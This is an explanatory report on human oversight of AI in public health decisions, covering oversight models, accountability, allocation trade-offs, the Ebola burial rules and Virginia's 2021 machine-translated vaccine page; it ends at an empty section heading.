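# Human oversight of AI in public health decisions, and where automated recommendations fail in culturally sensitive situations

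## AI in public health decisions and what human oversight means

Public health work protects and improves the health of populations. Governments do most of it, through health ministries, local health departments and international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). They track disease, run vaccination and screening programmes, inspect restaurants and give health advice. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that finds patterns in data and turns them into predictions, recommendations or text. Guidelines and academic authors commonly hold that a person must oversee such software, and Sreya (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in public health*, reports that WHO guidance treats human oversight as "non-negotiable". Human oversight can mean several quite different things, some much harder to put into practice than others.

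### How a public health decision differs from a doctor's

A public health decision is a choice by a health authority or programme that affects a population, such as whom to screen, where to send vaccines or what to tell the public. A doctor usually decides about one patient, who has come for help and can answer questions. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025) write in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* that the main differences are who is affected and who decides. Clinical choices are often made one to one, whereas policymakers, community leaders and the general public all have a stake in choices about populations. According to *Towards public health ethics*, the people who receive a public health intervention are mostly healthy and never asked for it. Usually only a small share of those who join a preventive programme benefit personally, so they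 have less reason than a sick patient to accept its risks. A health authority can also sometimes use the law to make them comply.

The University of Waterloo's *What is Public Health Ethics?* contrasts medicine, where the benefits and harms of a treatment tend to fall on the same person, with population measures, which can help one group and hurt another. Officials may not notice the harm because they have to work with totals and averages, which hide the interests of smaller groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* explains. For example, vaccination coverage of 90% across a district can conceal a settlement where hardly any child has had a dose.

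The data are often limited as well. WHO's *Guidance for managing ethical issues in infectious disease outbreaks* starts from the fact that officials must act quickly in an outbreak even with little evidence. Other pressures then influence their decisions. During COVID-19, according to *Whose fears count?*, governments often restricted travel on weak evidence, partly because the public expected visible action.

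Most public health measures work only if people comply. *Trust as a catalyst*, a study of behaviour during COVID-19, found that trust in government and trust in professionals both significantly affected whether people followed the rules. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* notes that even compulsory measures depend on individuals judging them appropriate and feasible. A statistically correct recommendation can therefore still fail because the people it concerns refuse it.

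### What the software produces and who acts on it

An automated recommendation is any software output that proposes or carries out an action, including scores, rankings, alerts, translations and chatbot answers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A forecast of measles cases is a prediction, and advice to send vaccine to a district is a recommendation. An official who accepts the advice makes the decision, and dispatching the lorry executes it. Software can stop after any of these stages or run through all of them, and this matters more for oversight than how sophisticated the software is.

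Disease surveillance is one of the older uses of AI in public health. Software scans clinic reports, laboratory results or online activity and produces forecasts and outbreak alerts, and epidemiologists decide whether to investigate. *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence* (Oleribe, Uzoaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea's disease control agency uses AI in its influenza and COVID-19 tracking to write weekly bulletins, which leaves its experts more time for analysis. The same review describes systems that issued false outbreak alerts because seasonal patterns or media coverage had changed the data.

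In screening, software scores an image such as a chest X-ray for the likelihood of a disease such as tuberculosis. A health worker then sends people who score above a set number, called the cut-off, for a further test and lets the others go home. A lower cut-off finds more sick people but also sends more healthy people for tests they do not need. Whoever sets the cut-off is therefore making a public health decision that applies to everyone screened.

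Allocation tools forecast demand for vaccines and medicines and recommend where to send them. A supply manager acts on the recommendations, or, in a more automated system, they go directly to the warehouse. The tools rely on a definition of "need" that a designer may have chosen long before any official sees a recommendation.

Public messaging increasingly relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that generate answers, summaries and translations. Oleribe and colleagues report that local health departments in the United States tried chatbots during the pandemic to answer questions about testing, vaccines and isolation, and that a partnership in rural India used one trained in regional dialects to teach people about maternal health and vaccine schedules. Members of the public often act on the output of these systems directly, with no official in between. Chassang and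 colleagues warn that generative systems can give markedly different answers when a user rephrases a question, and that they present false statements convincingly.

LLMs can also write epidemiological reports, and Oleribe and colleagues expect them to help draft policies that include a range of viewpoints. An official edits and signs the result. The likely weakness is that a draft leaves out an option or a community, which the official can easily miss because the text still reads fluently.

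### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does. Writers on the subject describe a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and acts on it:

- A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect.
- A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and steps in on exceptions.
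- A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its overall results, but does not see each output.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a practical guide for organisations, uses the first two terms and calls its broadest model "human-in-command", which is close to "over the loop". The guide also cautions that oversight has to be active, because reviewers may fail to question flawed outputs. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

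To see how the positions work in practice, suppose a health ministry with 40 districts runs a measles campaign and uses software at every step, from the first case reports to the messages parents read on their phones.

| Step | Software output | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the gap | Alert: cases rising where coverage is low | An epidemiologist confirms each alert before anyone acts | An epidemiologist watches alerts go out and cancels false ones | The ministry sets the alert level and reviews missed outbreaks |
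| Choose districts | Ranking of 40 districts by need | A committee approves the ranking | District officers can object before a deadline | The ministry decides what counts as need |
| Send doses | Delivery plan | A supply manager signs off each shipment | The manager watches stocks and halts odd shipments | The ministry fixes minimum stocks for remote clinics |
| Write the message | Draft text and translations | A fluent speaker approves each version | Staff follow public reactions and withdraw a bad message | The ministry chooses the topics and languages the software may handle |
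| Answer questions | Chatbot replies | A nurse approves each reply | A nurse watches conversations and takes over some of them | The ministry audits a sample of replies each month |

Approval is easy in the second row, where a committee has one list to read. It is close to impossible in the last row, because if parents send ten thousand questions a day, no team of nurses can read every answer before it is sent. The ministry could instead restrict the chatbot to a stock of approved answers or rely on escalation, in which the software hands a case to a qualified person.

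Mistakes at one step in the table also affect later steps. If the register leaves out nomadic families, their district looks well covered and drops down the ranking, so the manager who approves shipments at the third step sees nothing odd. An officer who knows the district might have caught the gap at the first step. A translated message can also be grammatical and still use a word for "injection" that local people connect with contraception. A reviewer who does not speak the language could approve the message without noticing the problem.

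For these reasons, a ministry might set different oversight thresholds for different outputs. An oversight threshold is a stated condition that determines how much human control a use of AI needs, or whether that use is allowed at all. The ministry could let the chatbot give clinic opening hours on its own, require it to pass questions about pregnancy to a nurse, and switch it off in any language that has not been locally validated. Local validation means testing a system before deployment on the population, language and setting in which it will be used.

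### Culturally sensitive situations: the Ebola burials

A situation is culturally sensitive when the meaning, acceptability or safety of advice depends on local language, beliefs, customs, family roles or past treatment by authorities. The burial rules during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa are a clear example, although they did not involve AI.

Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and the body of someone who has just died of it is highly infectious. Families in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone customarily washed and dressed their dead. WHO (2014) attributed at least 20% of new infections to burials. Tiffany, Dalziel and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial*, later investigated 45 unsafe burials and estimated an average of 2.58 potential further cases per burial. This estimate is uncertain because almost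 half of the people who touched a body had also cared for the patient before death and may have caught the virus then. Still, the core instruction that only trained and protected teams should handle the dead was sound.

For *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, Nielsen, Kidd and colleagues (2015) observed burial teams in three districts of Sierra Leone in September 2014. Relatives could wait up to five days for a team. Workers then put the dead in unmarked graves, sometimes more than one to a grave, and cemetery managers kept the families out. Many graves were also too shallow, which was bad infection control. In only 15 short interviews, the investigators found that people considered these burials undignified. They suspected that such treatment discouraged families from reporting deaths and so helped the virus spread.

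Liberia's president went further and ordered cremation, which broke a taboo, after heavy rain in Monrovia brought recently buried bodies back to the surface (*Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015*). Demand for treatment beds then fell. Health officials suspected that families were nursing the sick at home and burying the dead in secret, according to CIDRAP's November 2014 news report, *Revamped WHO burial protocols underscore dignity, religious practices*. For *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia*, Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues (2015) ran focus groups with 432 people. Participants said that families with money paid unofficial teams for a burial, while poorer families had to send their dead to the crematorium. They accepted that the number of bodies in August and September had made cremation necessary, but objected to how the authorities carried it out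 and to its continuing after deaths had fallen.

Sierra Leone issued a new national burial procedure in October 2014, and WHO announced a revised protocol in November. WHO had worked on it with the Red Cross, Christian and Muslim organisations and medical anthropologists, and consulted religious leaders in the affected countries. Trained teams still handled the body, but a Muslim family could now have a dry ablution, a purification rite without water, and a shroud. Relatives could help dig the grave and throw the first soil while a cleric prayed, and teams were to meet the family before putting on protective suits.

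Some evidence suggests that this helped. *Engaging religious leaders to promote safe burial practices* (Lyons, Winters and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey of 3,540 people in Sierra Leone from December 2014. Among those who had heard an imam or pastor advise against touching or washing the dead, 89% intended to accept a safe alternative to a traditional burial, compared with 77% of those who had not, but about 95% of both groups intended to avoid touching a body. The survey recorded intentions at a single moment and cannot show that the messages caused them. *Ebola and Public Authority* also mentions reports of secret burials in several parts of southern Sierra Leone, so acceptance was not complete.

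Local knowledge also made the medical advice more specific. *Risk behaviour associated with contracting the Ebola virus at funerals*, a study of Liberian funerals, found that kissing the deceased was the most common high-risk practice, which a general warning about "close contact" does not mention. Christian and Muslim rites differed enough to require separate advice.

### Three readings of "non-negotiable"

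People wrote, approved and enforced the early burial rules, and a president publicly ordered one of them, but human involvement did not prevent the failure. The early process lacked people who both knew what a burial meant to the bereaved and had the authority to change the instructions. Anyone calling for human oversight of AI therefore has to specify who the human is and what that person can do.

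Sreya calls human oversight "non-negotiable", along with accountability and safety, in describing WHO's guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. On the strictest reading, this means a human in the loop everywhere, with a person approving every output. That would rule out the chatbot in the measles campaign unless the ministry approved all its answers in advance.

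A looser reading requires only that a person can always intervene. Someone on the loop meets this requirement if they notice the problem in time and have the authority and technical means to stop the system. "Non-negotiable" may instead mean that a person is always answerable, so that a named official or institution must explain the outcome and put it right, even if nobody looked at the output that did the harm. This last reading is compatible with all three positions.

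Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee that the others are met. A clerk may approve every line of a ranking but have no power to suspend the programme, and a minister may be accountable for a system that sends messages faster than anyone can recall them. The ethical case and legal duties also differ for each demand.

Each reading of human oversight also calls for different evidence. For the approval reading, the most relevant evidence comes from experiments that measure how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, because a reviewer who misses most errors adds delay and little safety. For the power to intervene, records from working programmes are more useful, since they can show whether staff saw trouble coming and whether they could act on it. A high rate of missed errors would not refute the demand that someone be answerable, but it would make it unfair to blame the reviewer who clicked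 "approve".

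## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

Supporters of human oversight of public health AI commonly make five arguments. They say that only people can be held accountable for a decision, that authorities owe the public reasons for coercion and rationing, and that choices between groups are value judgements. They also say that affected people need someone who can hear their objections, and that the data leave out local knowledge.

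Only the argument from local knowledge depends mainly on people deciding better than software. The others would still apply to a system more accurate than any official. Such systems may already exist for some tasks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, with the caveat that such studies cover only part of clinical practice.

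### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

Antao, Rasheed and colleagues (2025), in *Reason and responsibility as a path toward ethical AI*, apply the accountability argument to public health. Someone has to answer for a decision that affects a whole population by explaining it and putting right any harm, and a machine cannot do this. They conclude that human public health practitioners must bear ultimate accountability for an AI system's performance.

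This conclusion is part of a wider framework that divides human reasoning into experience, understanding, judgement and decision. Antao and colleagues want people involved at each stage, to varying degrees, and want public health experts to contribute to the design before deployment. They borrow from Aristotle practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is good in a particular situation, and from Kant the demand for principles that apply to everyone. They also assume that AI can imitate moral reasoning but isn't capable of it. That assumption is disputable, but the accountability argument doesn't depend on it, because a health minister would still have to explain a failed campaign to parliament even if the software had reasoned faultlessly about ethics.

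The argument therefore supports the reading of "non-negotiable" on which someone is always answerable, and does not require a person to approve every output.

In practice, the wrong person may be held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

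One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft they had mostly been monitoring. American news outlets focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor.

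In the measles campaign, the supply manager who signs off each shipment could easily become a crumple zone. If children from the unregistered nomadic families catch measles, the manager will have signed the delivery plan without having had any say in what counted as need. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that human review is already moving responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. A public chatbot may have no operator. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites a warning that patients can become scapegoats too, and a parent who followed a chatbot's bad advice would be in a similar position.

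Elish's evidence covers public and press blame, mainly in the United States, but not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. Months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. This suggests that a health ministry could protect its staff by investigating the whole system before it names anyone.

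Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually refers to operators and rarely to designers or managers. Responsibility should therefore depend on control, so whoever bought the system, set its cut-off or defined need should answer for those choices. Antao and colleagues' phrase "human public health practitioners" is too broad for assigning responsibility this way, because it covers both the head of an agency and the nurse using the system.

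### Public justification and Green's critique

Health authorities can confine people to their homes and decide who goes without a scarce vaccine. The public justification argument for requiring a human decision is that an authority with such powers owes people reasons they can examine, and the output of opaque software is not such a reason, even when it is accurate. Sreya makes this argument, holding that public health decisions need transparent and democratic justification, which "black box" models undermine.

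Suppose an official orders a woman to stay home for ten days because a program has given her a risk score of 0.82. The score alone gives her nothing to examine or dispute. If the official instead says that she sat beside a confirmed case on a bus on Tuesday, she can reply that she was at work.

*Predicting pandemics, predicting people* (Adam, Osmaan and colleagues, 2026) turns the demand for reasons into tests for AI surveillance. An agency should use such surveillance only if less intrusive means cannot achieve a specific health aim and the intrusion is proportionate to the threat. Adam and colleagues distinguish forecasting disease in a population from classifying individuals by their predicted behaviour, such as whether they are likely to comply with rules. Individual predictions can be legitimate for a narrow purpose such as contact tracing, but persistent profiling may remain unjustified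 even if the predictions improve. They want the agency to disclose the system's purpose, data sources, uncertainty and performance across groups, and the basis on which people made the decision, but they do not ask for an account of every computation.

For coercive orders against individuals, this argument supports the strictest reading, in which a person approves each output, because each order needs its own reasons. When rationing vaccine, however, a ministry can publish and defend one distribution rule and remain answerable for its results without approving each delivery.

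In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that a reviewer provides the protection the public has been promised. He uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output, roughly a human in the loop. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

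Green identifies two flaws in policies that require a human decision. First, people cannot reliably check a tool's outputs, because they tend to accept wrong ones and override correct ones. Second, as a result, the requirement legitimises tools that an agency should not be using. Officials can answer any worry about errors or bias by pointing to the reviewer, and nobody has to show that the reviewer makes a difference.

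Green illustrates this with a case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green considers this contradictory because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court's concerns about fair procedure remain.

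He adds that even perfect reviewers would solve only part of the problem. A public health equivalent might be a system that identifies people likely to break quarantine so that police can watch them. Staff could remove every false match, and the surveillance would still be objectionable. It would also be harder to oppose, because the agency could cite its quality control.

Recent work raises similar doubts about newer systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of automation weakens the skills an overseer needs. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns American policymakers not to assume that a person who is present is exercising judgement.

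Green's examples come mostly from courts, policing and welfare, where one official handles many individual cases. His critique applies more strongly to a nurse approving chatbot replies all day than to a committee that has time to check one ranking against other information. The evidence on overrides is mixed, and Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

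He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people from these decisions. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that any human reviewers can do their job. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan before the agency uses the system. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for local government; city departments there have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The software's role should depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. The table below applies his scheme to invented public health cases.

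| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness of the software | Green's default | Public health case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Software decides, alone or with light supervision | Sending reminders for a second vaccine dose |
| Low | Low | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | Sorting clinic reports with an untested program |
| High | High | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | Dividing scarce vaccine using a reliable forecast |
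| High | Low | People decide alone | Issuing quarantine orders from an untested risk score |

Institutional oversight meets the demand for public justification better than a reviewer's sign-off does, because people can read and contest the reasons before the system affects them. But the process is slow. A ministry that starts it only once an epidemic has begun will probably either get approval too late for the tool to help or skip approval, so it would need to seek approval for emergency tools in advance.

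### Trade-offs between groups: a vaccine example

Any rule for dividing a scarce good favours some people over others. Facts about who would benefit do not determine who should have priority, so someone with the authority to set priorities has to decide. Sreya argues that trade-offs affecting whole populations require ethical judgement and political legitimacy. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, likewise describes the trade-offs inside AI systems as policy choices that need democratic accountability.

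An example with invented figures shows the limits of calculation. A ministry has 1,000 doses of vaccine for two districts of 1,000 people each, one in a city and one remote. Every 100 doses avert 2 deaths in the city and 1.5 in the remote district, perhaps because the disease spreads faster in crowded housing.

| Doses to city | Doses to remote district | Deaths averted in city | Deaths averted in remote district | Total |
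|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 750 | 250 | 15 | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

For every 100 doses the ministry moves out of the city, it averts 0.5 fewer deaths. Sending all the doses to the city averts 20 deaths and splitting them equally averts 17.5, so equal treatment results in 2.5 more deaths. Software can calculate this instantly and could do the same for 40 districts.

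An automated recommendation cannot settle whether equality justifies 2.5 deaths. One official may say that every life counts the same, so the ministry should save as many as possible. Another may reply that people in the remote district have an equal claim to protection, and that a government that sends them nothing treats them as lesser citizens. Better data would not resolve this disagreement, because both officials already accept every number in the table.

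Giving the program a weight for fairness still requires a value judgement from whoever chooses the weight. Suppose each death averted in the remote district counts *w* times as much as one in the city. A hundred doses then score 2 in the city and 1.5*w* in the remote district. If *w* is below 4/3, the program sends every dose to the city, and if *w* is above 4/3, it sends every dose to the remote district. At exactly 4/3, all splits score the same. No such weight makes the equal split the single best answer, so anyone who wants that split must tell the program to value equal shares directly, which is also a value judgement. A large language model could write a persuasive case for either allocation, but the ministry would still have to decide whether to accept it.

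The argument supports having a human over the loop who sets the goal. It also supports interpreting the requirement for a human decision to mean that someone is always answerable for that goal. Once the ministry has chosen equal shares and defended the choice in public, software can apply it to each shipment. Requiring a person to approve every output could undermine that choice. For example, a supply manager who diverts 100 doses to the city because they save more lives there has overruled the ministry. Santoro similarly warns that an override in one place has unintended effects on other communities. He wants people to settle the trade-offs before deployment and keep monitoring the results.

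Human decisions also take time, and delay leads to more deaths. Suppose that waiting for a committee makes each dose a tenth less effective because the disease has spread further. The equal split then averts 15.75 deaths, 1.75 fewer than it would have without the wait. On these grounds alone, the committee would have to prevent at least 1.75 deaths to justify the delay. Adam and colleagues describe an early-warning system that gave a median of 9.3 days' notice before official confirmation of an outbreak, though they caution against generalising from its results. A committee that met once a week could use up seven of those days. But acting on every alert at once would mean responding to false alarms, which made up nearly a quarter of that system's alerts. Choosing the allocation rule before the doses arrive, as Santoro's approach would suggest, removes much of the delay without leaving the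 value judgement to software.

### A hearing for people who object

Any system will be wrong about some people, and they are often the first to notice. Software can record their complaints and reapply a rule, but only a person with authority can accept that the rule was wrong and change it. Adam and colleagues argue on similar grounds that people must be able to contest consequential decisions and get redress from identifiable institutions.

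In the measles campaign, nomadic parents might ask why no vaccination team has come. A chatbot that consults the register will tell them that their district is fully covered, and an automated complaints system that uses the same register will reject their appeal. A district officer can ask them how many children they have and where they are camped, but also needs the power to act on the answers. Adam and colleagues regard oversight as meaningful only when people can question, override and interrupt the system. This argument supports requiring that a person can always intervene, but not that someone must approve each reply in advance.

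Many laws try to provide a hearing after the decision has been made. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey gave people subject to a solely automated decision the right to ask for human intervention. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right, and that a remedy can be slow. The problem may be worse in public health. Residents of the remote district might never learn that an allocation took place, and the family of someone who dies cannot know whether one more dose would have saved that person.

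The hearing could also become a formality. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint in which Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review in health care offers more symbolic reassurance than real protection, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. The viewpoint draws on social theory and earlier research and concerns clinicians, but the same pressures could affect an officer who has 300 complaints to read and no authority to change the ranking. The officer may lack all four conditions in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*: knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene.

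Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend that clinicians treat AI as one input to a joint deliberation, that liability shift from individual clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and that communities share in governance, with authority to suspend a harmful system. Of these, community authority best addresses Green's objection about the burden on individuals. A council with members from the nomadic families could halt the ranking for everyone, without waiting for each parent to discover the error and complain. Adam and colleagues also favour community oversight and advisory panels, but a panel that can only advise would depend on the ministry's willingness to act on its advice.

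Giving a community the power to suspend a system has drawbacks. Suspending a flawed ranking may delay vaccine for districts it served well, and the leaders on a council may not speak for women or smaller groups. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system as well as on its design. On this view, a council needs regular contact with the officials who run the ranking, because the power to suspend it is of little use to people who hear about problems months later.

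### Local knowledge and reviewers who lack it

The last argument is that a good decision often depends on facts about language, belief and custom that the data omit, so the decision should involve people who know them. Sreya notes that models trained mainly on urban data often miss rural patterns of disease, informal care and differences in access between men and women. For similar reasons, participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* wanted local experts to review systems built on data from richer countries.

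Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, grounds the argument in the philosophical concept of epistemic injustice, the harm done to people as knowers. It can occur when prejudice leads a listener to discount what someone says, or when people lack shared concepts to describe an experience. Both forms can affect health data. A survey team may ignore a midwife's account because she has no formal qualification. A database with no category for traditional healers may list their patients as people who sought no care, and a program trained on it will then treat those patients as indifferent to their health. Adding more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

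This argument supports giving human reviewers the power to intervene, and for messages on sensitive subjects it can support requiring them to approve each version. In both cases, the reviewer must have the missing knowledge.

Officials often lack knowledge of local customs too, as the early Ebola burial rules showed, and they have biases of their own. Green cites research in which American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A district officer who can change a vaccine ranking could favour relatives or members of the same ethnic group. A ranking program at least applies one rule to every district, and auditors can inspect it.

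Santoro goes further and argues that local cues belong in the model. His example is a system that detects threats among vehicles. A white van means little by itself, but responders may notice an unusual combination of route, location and timing. If such cues are systematic enough to guide people, he argues, designers can and should include them so that the system applies them consistently. In a vaccination campaign, designers could add market days, fasting periods and herders' seasonal routes.

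This works for stable facts that people are willing to share, but less well for a recent rumour or a ritual whose meaning families explain only to someone they trust. Designers also have to know which cues to ask about. Before the protests over Ebola burials, a team building a burial database might have recorded protective suits and grave depth without thinking to ask whether relatives could attend.

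Lockwood therefore wants affected communities involved from the beginning. Under her framework, developers examine whose knowledge the data contain, work out meanings with communities, and remain accountable after launch. She acknowledges that perspectives will conflict and that handling them requires continuing dialogue. Her case is philosophical, and whether joint design improves health is a separate empirical question. Joint design does answer part of the objection about ignorant officials, since it brings in people with knowledge the officials lack.

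People involved in the design cannot anticipate every problem, so those near the system still need a way to report trouble. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, by someone operating the system, from systemic oversight, by people such as developers who can change it. Operators report problems they cannot fix to the people who can change the system. A village health worker who hears a new rumour could report it in the same way, provided that someone at the ministry reads the report and can withdraw the message.

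Qualified reviewers are often scarcest where local knowledge matters most. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have very large patient loads and little time. They call oversight that assumes continuous human availability there "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing". If a ministry requires a nurse fluent in a minority language to approve every chatbot reply in that language, its speakers get no service when no such nurse is free. Some parents will then not learn where the measles clinic is, and some of their children may die.

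A shortage of reviewers does not make the software safer. If few nurses speak a language, there is probably also little written text in it for a model to learn from, so errors are more likely and fewer people can notice them. The ministry has to use its few fluent speakers where they can help most. For example, one nurse and two community elders could write the chatbot's approved answers before the launch.

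## Documented failures of automated outputs in public health

Journalists documented two American institutions that published automated outputs during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign and soon had to change them. The Virginia Department of Health used software to translate a vaccine page, and nobody had to approve the translation before the public saw it. Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a formula to rank its staff for vaccination, and people gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had reviewed the ranking.

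### The Virginia mistranslation

Virginia's health department wrote its answers to frequently asked questions in English and used Google Translate, a free automated service, to offer its website in more than 90 languages. In January 2021 the English text was "the vaccine is not required", meaning that the state would not force anyone to have it. WRIC, a Richmond television station, reported that the Spanish version was "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". "Required" can mean either compulsory or needed, and the software used a Spanish word closer to the second meaning.

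The software worked without human review. The Virginia Department of Health states in an undated notice that the page changes instantly when a visitor selects a language, and that the department does not control the quality of the result. Staff could still have checked the Spanish page after it went live, but the error remained for nearly a month, according to Type Investigations (2021), a non-profit newsroom.

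Students at George Mason University were the first to notice, according to a summary by the American Translators Association (2021). They told their teacher, Rebecca Vargas-Jackson, who belonged to the state's Vaccination Advisory Workgroup, and the group raised the problem at a meeting. The Virginian-Pilot newspaper then made it public. The correction depended partly on luck, because most people who misread a health website don't know anyone who advises the state.

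The department's director of communications, Maria Reppas, defended the wording. She told WRIC that many Spanish speakers read the sentence as intended, to mean that the vaccine was not mandatory. By the time WRIC published her defence, the website had a new sentence that used the word "obligatoria" (compulsory), explained that there were no legal penalties for refusing, and recommended the vaccine. Reppas did not answer when WRIC asked whether the department had updated the page.

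Her defence had some merit, since a Spanish speaker can use "no es necesario" to mean "you don't have to". But a vaccine page needs wording that readers cannot easily take to mean the vaccine is pointless. Because the phrase can be read either way, a human reviewer might also have approved the original translation. A bilingual employee who had just read the English would probably have understood the Spanish in the same sense. A better check would be to show the Spanish alone to a few people from the intended audience and ask them what they think the advice is.

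The harm is unknown, and neither WRIC nor Bell identifies anyone who refused a dose because of the page. Bell reported in *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* that in mid-January, Latinos made up 21% of Virginia's COVID-19 hospital patients but only 9% of the people who had received a dose. The mistranslation cannot explain much of that gap, because Virginia opened appointments to people aged 65 and over, and to those with certain medical conditions, only around the middle of January. Most readers of the page could not yet have booked one.

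Bell also quotes the journalist Sabrina Moreno, who reported that the department's other main sources of translation were three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. Luis Oyola of the Legal Aid Justice Center, which had contact with immigrant communities, said he had been warning the state since March 2020, ten months before the error, that it needed translated and culturally competent materials. People with relevant knowledge had therefore raised the problem, but they had no authority over what the department published.

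### Virginia's later use of machine translation

The department used Google Translate again within weeks. In February 2021 it opened a vaccine registration site whose Spanish version was an automated translation of the English form, according to Graham in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*. Mel Leonor, a reporter whose first language is Spanish, called the result "workable but not adequate". Elizabeth Guzman, a state legislator, urged the department to hire professional translators, or at least email its more than 5,000 employees to find one or two who spoke Spanish.

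The problem went beyond one department. In December 2021, a state audit found that Virginia's agencies had done a poor job of informing almost half a million residents with little or no English about their services, according to the Associated Press's *Virginia audit critical of language access at state agencies* (2021). These residents had to use documents and websites whose translations barely met basic standards.

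By the time the Virginia Department of Health wrote its *Language and Disability Access Plan* for 2025–2027, it had a language access coordinator and a manager for translation. The plan describes a library of translated documents for staff and a requirement that offices use qualified translators. The department also acknowledges that a word-for-word translation may fail to convey the intended message. In such cases it prefers "transcreation", which means rewriting a text for its new audience. Yet the plan still lists creating guidelines for machine translation and AI as an action step for staff, more than four years after the department's best-known error.

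Its website had moved from Google Translate to Smartling, a commercial platform that Virginia's state agencies share. The Commonwealth tells agencies in its technical guidance that software will translate all their web content. The state's IT agency also budgets for professional linguists to review the top content on the main agency websites. Agencies can identify those pages from traffic figures and can also nominate critical pages that few people visit.

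This arrangement gives people more control than the department had in 2021. Its language access team can now find a poor translation, report it and have it corrected, and its translation manager wrote a Spanish style guide for the software to follow. In oversight terms, staff are now "on the loop", and a linguist may also review the most important pages. Smartling reuses earlier translations, so one correction could improve several pages, but an unnoticed error could also spread.

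Two gaps remain. A page that the department writes on the first day of an outbreak has no traffic figures, so it will reach a linguist quickly only if someone nominates it. The website also supports only eleven languages, counting English and two forms of Chinese. It leaves out Pashto, Dari, Haitian Creole, Amharic and Russian, which are all on the department's list of priority languages for translated documents.

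Responsibility is also unclear. In its notice about Google Translate, the department declined responsibility for accuracy and told users with questions to consult the English original, which is little help to someone who cannot read English. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Translation Disclaimer*, which covers Smartling, likewise does not guarantee accuracy and states that the translations are not legally binding. If human oversight means that someone must answer for an output, these notices work against it, because they leave the risk with readers who are poorly placed to detect an error.

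### Machine translation on other health websites

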